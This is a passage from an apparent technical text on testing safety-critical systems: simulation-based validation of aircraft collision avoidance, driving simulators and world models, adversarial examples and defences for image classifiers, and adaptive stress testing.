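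A table covering every combination of variables would need far more data than exist, so the researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. They chose among possible diagrams using a statistical score that penalises unnecessary links. For aircraft flying without air traffic control, the best-scoring network had 9,296 parameters, compared with 16 for a network with no links and 7.7 million for one with every link. The finished model is a written operational profile that includes frequencies, which nobody can produce for camera images.

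Espindle and colleagues used 500,000 generated encounters to compare version 7.1 of TCAS with version 7.0. They drew dangerous encounters more often than real traffic produces them and corrected the results with weights. They ran each encounter with TCAS on neither aircraft, on one and on both, and with pilots who followed its instructions or ignored them. Their main measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision in an encounter, with TCAS) / P(near collision in an encounter, without TCAS).

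Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended in a near collision. When both aircraft carried version 7.1 and both pilots responded, the risk ratio was 1.59%, compared with 1.61% for version 7.0. No flight test could detect a difference that small. The simulation also separated the near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from the new ones it caused. The new ones came to 0.31% of the number that occurred without TCAS. The pilots' responses mattered far more than the version. If one pilot ignored the instructions, the risk ratio for version 7.1 rose sixfold, to 9.61%.

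The scores also depend heavily on the traffic. The table gives risk ratios for the same software, version 7.0, on the American encounter model and on an earlier European one.

| Situation | American model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot does not respond | 9.85% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 23.1% |

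Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how aircraft fly during encounters. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft are in level flight, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one, and TCAS is worse at predicting the altitude of an aircraft that is climbing or descending. Part of the gap may come from the modelling, because the European data came from radars in southern England and France that covered more traffic near airports, and the two teams processed their data differently. An engineer who tested only on the American model would still have underestimated the risk in European traffic, by more than half when the pilot does not respond.

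### Thirty billion flight hours

ACAS X makes decisions using a large table. For each combination of relative altitude, climb rates and time remaining, the table lists a penalty for each possible instruction, and the system picks the instruction with the lowest penalty. A program fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers then spent 15 months alternating between testing in simulation and making adjustments.

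EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the largest evaluation of ACAS Xa, the airliner version. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, built a new encounter model from 12 million flight hours of radar data. In every encounter in its safety tests, the aircraft passed less than 500 feet apart horizontally, so only vertical separation could prevent a near collision. The tests covered about 140 million combinations of encounter and system behaviour and took three months on cloud computers.

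EUROCONTROL equates these encounters with about 30 billion flight hours, ten times the 3 billion needed to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The program simulated only about 2.7 million hours, in 140 million runs of about 70 seconds each. The rest of the 30 billion hours consists of flight in which no other aircraft is near and a collision avoidance system has nothing to do. The method works because the system acts only on rare demands, which is also why Sizewell B's protection software was testable. The question is also easier than the one Butler and Finelli asked about flight control. EUROCONTROL had to show that ACAS Xa was no worse than TCAS on average and not seriously worse in any area it examined, rather than that ACAS Xa almost never failed.

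Compared with TCAS, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed instructions and by about 47% when one pilot did not, while issuing about 60% fewer alerts. It did slightly worse between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots responded. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has proposed allowing aircraft to carry either system.

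The tests did not cover every kind of encounter. EUROCONTROL simulated no encounters among three or more aircraft, because too few European ones were on record to fit a model. It relied instead on tests done for the system's technical standard. Simultaneous alerts against two intruders make up less than 1% of alerts, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009) found that encounters with several aircraft were more frequent than engineers had expected. Before that study, nobody had used encounter models to test the part of TCAS that handles them. New kinds of aircraft also need new scenarios. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a set of encounters in which one aircraft hovers while another passes, loiters, lands or takes off.

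The tracking software, which turns radio signals into positions, also had much less testing than the decision logic. EUROCONTROL estimates this testing at tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL also mentions two recent bugs in TCAS tracking software that appeared in service despite careful validation and took more than a year to detect and correct.

A fault in version 7.0 of TCAS shows what this kind of simulation can find. European simulations revealed in early 2000 that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft moved the same way. Espindle and colleagues report that this fault probably contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. Version 7.1 corrected the fault, but only after the collision.

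The second fault was that some pilots misunderstood the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told them to climb or descend more slowly. Monitoring of real flights between 2001 and 2005 showed that an unexpectedly high number did the opposite. A simulation with the standard pilot could not have revealed this, because that pilot is modeled as always responding correctly. Version 7.1 changed the words to "Level off, level off".

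### Driving simulators and what they leave out

A street is much harder to model than two aircraft in an empty sky. A driving simulator may have to represent dozens of road users and produce the images the car uses to locate them. Developers use several kinds of simulator, each of which models some of this accurately by simplifying the rest.

The simplest kind of simulator replays recorded drives. Developers feed the stored sensor data to a new version of the software and see what it would have done. The images and the behaviour of other road users are real, so replay is a good test of perception. But the recording stays the same whatever the new software does, so replay can test the first moment of a decision but not its consequences. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the cameras still show the view from where the original car was. A simulator that replays only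 the positions of other vehicles can move the tested car, but the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive through it.

Closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what it encounters next, needs other road users that react. Programmers can give them simple rules, such as keeping a safe gap, or train them on recordings of real drivers. Gigaflow uses copies of the tested driver instead. Drivers that follow rules are usually too orderly. Recordings contain few examples of the reckless behaviour that matters most, and copies of one network may come to drive in ways that people don't. These simulators also usually leave out the cameras.

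Game engines can generate simulated camera images. CARLA, an open-source simulator that Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the Unreal Engine, software made for video games, to draw streets, traffic and weather. The simulator records what every object is and where it stands, so the test oracle needs no human labels. But the simulated world contains only what its designers have built, and its images look different from real photographs. A detector may therefore recognise CARLA's pedestrians but miss real ones, or the reverse.

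Another method rebuilds a scene from the recordings of a real drive. Software combines the camera images with data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a three-dimensional scene that it can draw from new viewpoints. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs. The results look realistic near the original route, but no longer do when the simulated car strays far from it, because no camera recorded the surfaces that should now be visible. Developers can also rebuild only the places and events that one of their cars has recorded.

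World models such as OmniDreams avoid that limit by generating each frame from what came before. They can show a street that nobody filmed and continue it whatever the car does. But nothing in them enforces the laws of physics, so an object may change shape or disappear. They also provide no exact record of where things are unless the developer supplies the layout of the scene, so somebody has to work out from the images whether the car hit anything.

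### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a world model in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images, in the format its cars' sensors produce.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can change the layout of the scene, including the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, or ask for a new scene. The examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Waymo also converts ordinary dashcam videos into simulations of what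 its car would have sensed on the same road. It has a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes.

The announcement contains example clips but no measurements. Waymo did not report how closely the generated camera and lidar data match real recordings, or whether its driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. It could check both against its own recordings for an ordinary street, but not for a tornado, because it generates such events precisely because its cars almost never record them. Engineers have something worth investigating if the car fails to brake for a generated elephant, but they learn less if it brakes, because a real elephant might produce different lidar readings.

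In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted the video generator Veo to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after each of its commands. The team used it to test eight versions of a policy, the learned program that turns images and instructions into movements, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Tests in the generated videos correctly predicted which versions would perform better, including in scenes edited to contain unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

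A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but it is weaker evidence about safety. A world model that makes every object slightly too easy to grasp may still rank eight policies correctly while overstating how often each succeeds. A claim about a failure rate requires those success rates to be accurate as well.

### Do simulated miles count as evidence?

Driverless-car companies often cite the distance their software has covered in simulation. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) puts Waymo's total by then at more than 15 billion miles. Critics have long questioned such totals. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) pointed out that a developer can easily accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) made a similar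 point about testing that avoids the risky parts of the conditions a car is meant to handle.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on formal verification, has developed the objection furthest. He argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that simulated mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. Testers of ordinary software can measure coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that their tests have run. No comparable measure exists for a learned driver. Testers can record which parts of a neural network become active, but this does not show which road situations the tests have covered. These situations combine many road layouts with many arrangements of traffic, speed and weather. Sifakis concludes that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence, however many miles it covers.

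This conclusion is too strong, because the 3/p bound requires no measure of coverage. A random sample from the true operational profile will contain each kind of situation about as often as it occurs. EUROCONTROL's tests were random in this sense, and their result was usable because EUROCONTROL had fitted its encounter model to radar data, checked the generated encounters against real ones and documented what the model left out. Companies that quote a mileage total seldom publish anything equivalent. Sifakis is right to ask how the simulated miles correspond to real ones, because without an answer the total cannot support a claim about the failure rate.

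A large total of simulated miles can be badly misleading if the simulator leaves out a hazard. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles on real roads and the car always crashes when it does. Without that hazard, 15 billion simulated miles will include no such crashes, while the same distance on real roads would include about 1,500.

#### The reply from scenario-based testing

Many developers accept that mileage is a poor measure and count situations instead. They list dangerous ones, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, and simulate each at many speeds and distances. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes such a programme for conflicts that other road users start. Waymo takes the situations from human crash data, its own driving and expert knowledge, and compares its software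 with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the hazard. The researchers argue that their scenarios have converged on a representative set for the areas where the cars operate.

The saving can be very large. If the listed situations together arise f times per mile, and the car causes a death in a fraction p of them, its death rate per mile is

f × p + r,

where r is the rate of deaths in all situations that are not on the list. Suppose that f is one in a thousand. To keep f × p below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, p must be below about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 275,000 runs without a death, provided that the tester draws the situations in their true proportions. At 20 seconds each, the runs come to about 1,500 hours of driving, compared with 11 million hours for 275 million miles. With four realistic cameras, at the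 speed and price assumed earlier for OmniDreams, the cost falls from $110 million to about $15,000.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many of the scenarios used to test self-driving cars are unfair and others are too lenient. A scenario is unfair if another vehicle cuts in too close for any car to brake in time, because testers learn nothing about the driver from the crash. A green light can be too lenient a test, because a car that passes it without changing speed may be driving well or ignoring traffic lights. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human largely solves the first problem, since a crash that such a driver could not have avoided need not count against the car. Solving the second requires better scoring rules, such as one that also scores the car at the same junction with a red light.

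Their more serious criticism is that testers often run only the hardest version of a scenario and assume that a car that passes it will pass easier ones. Testers may also assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most violated these assumptions. Sifakis gives the example of a car that handles a complex intersection but fails at a simpler one.

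These results are a strong argument against testing only the extremes. They are a weaker argument against random sampling within each scenario, because the calculation of p does not assume that hard and easy cases are related. Cheap computing makes it practical to run the easy cases too. Commercial driving software may also be more consistent than the eight open autopilots, although outsiders have few ways to check.

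The larger weakness of scenario-based testing is r. Engineers working on aircraft collision avoidance can keep it small because every mid-air collision involves another aircraft nearby, and radar records almost all of those encounters. Nothing limits the situations on a road in the same way. If a list has converged, r should be low, and the 3/p bound gives an idea of how low. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles without meeting a new kind of dangerous situation, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that new kinds arise fewer than three times per 10 million miles. That upper limit is still 27 times the rate of deaths in human driving, though most of the new situations would not kill anyone.

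Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. If no new kind of situation had come up in those miles, the upper limit on how often one occurs would fall to 1.5 per 100 million miles, close to the rate of deaths in human driving. That much driving can therefore support a much stronger claim than simulation alone about how complete the developer's list of situations is, as long as the developer decides what counts as new before looking at the data.

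## How do adversarial examples turn testing into a search?

A tester who draws situations at random, or works through a list, will miss failures that are extremely rare or that nobody thought of. With a neural network, the tester can also search for them. The network is a chain of simple arithmetic, so a program can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a mistake, and then make them. Researchers call an input found this way an adversarial example. They have studied the method most thoroughly on image classifiers.

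### Photographs that became ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with images that a network classified correctly. For each one they chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value in x + r between 0 and 1.

Here x is the image written as a list of pixel values, r is the change, f is the classifier and l is the wrong label. The size of the change, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so the researchers used a standard optimisation routine to approximate the solution. It succeeded on every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on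 a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and people could hardly see it.

Random changes did far less damage. One small network for reading handwritten digits made no mistakes on images with random noise of size 0.1, but it got every image wrong after a change of size 0.058 found by search. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could barely read the digits, accuracy was still 51%.

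Some of the changes also worked on networks they had not been built for. Images altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20% error rate in a separate network with two layers of 100 units. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve reliability by having several networks vote. Separately trained networks appear to share some weaknesses, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

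### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by

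ε × m × n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If the average weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by one brightness step, or 1/255, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a classifier that uses the logistic function to convert the score to a probability, as is usual, this is enough to raise the probability of "ostrich" from 5% to 95%. Nobody looking at the picture would notice a change of one brightness step.

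Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and the tester picks each change's direction by tossing a coin, the score typically moves by only about 0.015 (the square root of 150,528, times 0.01, divided by 255). The chance of moving it by even 0.59, a tenth of what the attacker achieves, is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. A tester who tried only random noise would correctly conclude that noise of this size almost never causes an error, but would miss the failure that the attacker finds.

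A real network has many layers instead of one list of weights. The gradient takes the place of the weights. For each input, it gives the rate at which the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, would change if that input rose slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes this for all 150,528 inputs at once and typically costs about as much as two ordinary runs. Nudging the inputs one at a time would take 150,528 runs to get the same information. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

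x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

In this formula, x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y the correct label. L is the loss, θ the network's weights, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. On handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered versions without difficulty.

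One step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so several small steps usually do better. The repeated version is called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

t is the step number and α is the step size. The projection Π brings any value more than ε from the original image back within that distance. A search may start from a random point near the image, take ten to a thousand steps, and then restart from another point.

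The linear explanation is probably incomplete. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at edges, and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument requires the image and its altered version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more edges than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic above still explains why a coordinated change is more effective than a random one, and the attack works whichever account of the function's shape is right.

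### A measurement that works in one direction

The search also avoids the shortage of test oracles. A tester who starts with a labelled photograph and changes it too little for a person to notice can assume that the old label still applies. A program can therefore generate any number of difficult, labelled tests without further human labelling. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no change within ε that causes an error.

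A successful attack produces an image that anyone can use to see the network fail. A failed attack is inconclusive, because there may be no such image or the search may have been poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Goodfellow and Papernot describe the same problem in terms of bounds in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Finding n failures shows that there are at least n, but an engineer wants to know that there are at most n.

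Random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate through the 3/p bound, but an unsuccessful search for adversarial examples cannot, because each step depends on the last and none is a random draw from the operational profile. A published robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value, apart from the sampling error of the test set, and better attacks can lower it.

### Defences that passed weak tests

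Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and most of those that looked strong had been tested with a weak search. One early idea was to detect altered images rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. One trained the network to give altered digits an extra label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of new adversarial images when the attacker did not know about it. But the detector was part of a neural network, so an attacker who knew about it could search for a change that produced an ordinary wrong label instead. This worked every time, and the changes were only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector. Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

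Other defences made the gradient useless. A designer might pass the image through a filter that has no gradient, or add randomness so that the gradient changes direction on each run. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples, although they still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on this effect. To get past a filter, they ran the network normally but computed the gradient as though the filter left the image unchanged. To deal with randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh.

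Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a search may have failed because the test was faulty. One is that repeated steps do worse than a single step. Another is that an attacker who can see the gradient does worse than one who can't. A third is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image, when it could replace the whole picture. These checks take little effort, and similar ones would be useful in other kinds of automated testing.

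By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences with attacks designed specifically for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or had set the search to maximise a quantity that did not reliably lead to a wrong label. In the second case even a perfect search could fail, so more computing would not have helped. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. This may be less true now that language models can write and debug attack code.

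One approach held up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on adversarial examples, which they generated afresh throughout training. In symbols, they looked for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any change within the limit and the average runs over the training images. PGD does the inner part and ordinary training does the outer part. To see whether PGD was missing much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, their network kept an accuracy of 46% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255.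 Later and stronger attacks have lowered that only to 44%.

### AutoAttack and the scores in 2026

In response to the series of broken defences, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress slows. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. At Croce and Hein's settings, one image takes at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 ordinary runs of the model. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 therefore take up to 19 million gradient steps and 50 million runs, which cheap GPUs have made routine.

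Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The table shows the results for four of the defences on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 59.5% |
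| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% |

The second defence in the table had the best published score but turned out to be much weaker than the first. The weak tests had therefore misled researchers about both how well the defences worked and which ideas worked.

The third defence shows why AutoAttack needs different kinds of search. In each layer of the network, k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output change abruptly and the gradient unreliable. The attack that looks for the smallest change found no failures. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy from 79% to 20%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.5%. Restarting Square Attack 30 times helped reduce it to 7.4%. On a different network with the same defence,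 an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence cut accuracy to 0.16%.

Even for defences that do not interfere with the gradient, the choice of attack affects the result. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers under both AutoAttack and 100 steps of PGD. For eleven of them, the result was 2.3 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack.

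RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that lowers a score. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 model, which dates from 2024, classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary network of a similar type classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% under attack. The runner-up's 75.28% under AutoAttack would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. The best accuracy under attack had risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to about 66% in late 2020 and 71% in 2023. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score under attack on RobustBench was 42.66%.

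*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates an average robust accuracy of 46.69% for the 30 models on the ImageNet leaderboard, even when the attacker can change each colour value by only 4/255. The defended models are also about 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. Training a car's detector to resist attacks could therefore make it less accurate on the images it will usually receive.

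More computing will not easily raise these scores. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million artificial pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they fit curves to the results of smaller training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the chips then current, unless training methods improve.

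Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the images that had fooled their model. In this small study, human accuracy was near 90% too, because the attack had changed about one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. On pictures this small, a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into something that people don't call a horse. The oracle is wrong about those pictures and the network's answer may be reasonable, so a network would have to give labels that people reject to get a perfect score.

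### Tests guided by a network's neurons

A tester can also steer the search towards parts of the network that earlier tests have not used, much as later fuzzers do with ordinary programs. Standards for aircraft and car software call for measures of code coverage, but *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers can't realistically apply them to learned models. A network's program is mostly multiplication and addition, so processing a single photograph may run nearly every line of it.

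In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small units of arithmetic, and its output is high for some images and low for others. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Their tool, DeepXplore, gives the same image to several networks trained for the same task. It uses gradients to alter the image so that one network disagrees with the rest and inactive neurons become active. It treats the disagreement as a sign of error. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including one in a steering model that turned the wrong way when the picture of the road became slightly darker. It misses an error if all the networks make the same one.

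DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues introduced in 2018, applied the idea to driving. It blurred and rotated road images, changed their brightness and added artificial rain and fog, favouring combinations that raised neuron coverage. It counted a large change in the steering angle as an error. DeepTest too found thousands of errors, in three models from a public driving competition.

These tools find faults, but neuron coverage may contribute little to their success. Zenan Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that, among test sets of natural images, those with higher coverage did not reliably contain more misclassified images. They suspected that the faults credited to coverage came from the adversarial search that ran alongside it. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to an adversarial attack and found that increasing coverage led to fewer faults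 and made the images less natural.

One likely reason is that neuron coverage considers each neuron separately, while the network's output depends on how they combine. A small adversarial change can change the network's label while activating only neurons that earlier tests had already activated, so a test set can reach every neuron and still miss the failure. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe, though low coverage may be a useful sign that a test set is narrow.

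### Rain, glare and odd objects

How much adversarial examples matter for safety depends partly on whether anyone is attacking. An attacker chooses the input, so a failure matters even if that input would almost never arise by chance. If nobody is attacking, it matters a great deal how often such inputs arise. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fails on about 5% of unaltered pictures and on 100% under attack, and only the first figure estimates how often it would fail on similar pictures in use. The second is closer to a measure of how well the network has learned what the objects look like. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats adversarial robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy, since slight changes to a picture do not reduce people to guessing.

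Tiny changes to every pixel are also a poor model of what goes wrong on a road. A raindrop on the lens, low sun, or a one-pixel sideways shift of a high-contrast picture can turn part of an image from dark to bright, a change far larger than 8/255. A standard attack never tries these changes because they exceed the limit ε, so a detector could do well under AutoAttack and still miss a pedestrian through a wet windscreen. Goodfellow and Papernot call the usual limits somewhat arbitrary. Researchers chose them because people agree that every image within them shows the same thing, but the full set of pictures that show a pedestrian is much larger and has no simple formula.

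*RobustBench* has a separate ranking for common corruptions, based on image collections that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog, snow and camera noise, at five strengths each. These tests measure average performance on a fixed list of corruptions and involve no search, so the results are easier to relate to ordinary use but less likely to expose the worst case.

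A tester can also limit the search to realistic changes. The search might adjust the density of fog, the angle of the sun and the position of a shadow instead of 150,528 separate colour values. With so few quantities, random trials or a simple search may be enough. A search that averages over many viewpoints can also produce physical adversarial examples. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. The turtle's appearance would not arise by accident, but the experiment showed that adversarial examples can survive changes of angle, distance and lighting.

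Realistic changes make the oracle harder to define. People agree that an image still shows a pedestrian after its brightness changes by one step, but in thick enough fog nobody could see the pedestrian, so the tester has to decide how thick the fog must be before a miss no longer counts as a failure. For driving, a tester can avoid some of this difficulty by searching over whole scenes in a simulator for ones that lead to collisions.

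## How can rare failures be found and counted with fewer runs?

A tester who searches a simulator for collisions may want examples of failures, which engineers can study and repair, or an estimate of how often failures will happen in use. A method that is excellent at producing examples can be useless for making the estimate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that if a tester knew which starting situation was the most dangerous, the quickest way to see a failure would be to run that situation repeatedly. This would soon produce plenty of failures, but the tester would learn nothing about other situations or about how often the dangerous one arises in use.

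### Steering the simulator towards a crash

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program controls everything random in a simulation and tries to make the tested system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes how researchers used this method on prototypes of ACAS X. The random part was what the pilots did when no instruction was in force, such as how they turned, climbed and changed speed. Once a second, the program chose the pilots' next commands, and the simulator moved the aircraft forward.

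The opponent's total score for a run is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R, if the run ends in a near mid-air collision, or

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d, if it does not.

Here xₜ stands for the commands chosen at step t, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is their probability under the encounter model when the aircraft are in state sₜ. R is a fixed reward and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so a higher sum means a more probable sequence of events. If R is large enough, the opponent first learns to cause a near collision and then looks for a more probable way of causing one. The penalty d helps before the opponent has found any near collisions, because its score improves as the aircraft come closer together.

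Without the probability term, the search would mostly return failures that nobody can prevent. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, but drivers rarely do.

The opponent could not access the internal state of the compiled ACAS X program, so it could not save a promising point in a simulation and return to it. Instead, the opponent recorded the random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulator's random choices) and replayed them from the start. It then tried different continuations, favouring those that had scored well but also trying some it had rarely tried before.

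The researchers searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions from 18. With three aircraft, they found near collisions from 25 of 100. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

Most of the failures involved unusual flying. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction and then obeyed it. A more important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they never separated vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

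The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search caused a near collision, and it is a very poor guide to the failure rate. In random simulations with the same encounter model, a later version of ACAS X had 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, about a thousandth of 18%. The probabilities of the sequences found don't give the failure rate either, because it depends on all the failing sequences together, including those the search never tried. The model gave one of the sequences found a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is useful for ranking it against others. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none, as with adversarial examples.

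A variant of the method compares two systems by rewarding the opponent when only one of them has a near collision. Over 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X was also safer in the random simulations, but the ratio of 39 to 28 does not measure how much safer it is.

### Searching for a broken requirement

Falsification is a search for any run that violates a written requirement, however improbable. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) applied it to driving in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. They wrote their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. It can express requirements such as "the gap to every other vehicle always stays above two metres". A program gives each run a robustness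 score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. For this example, the score is the smallest gap in metres minus two, so a run with a smallest gap of five metres scores 3 and one with half a metre scores −1.5. An optimiser changes the scene, including the positions, speeds and colours of other cars, to push the score below zero.

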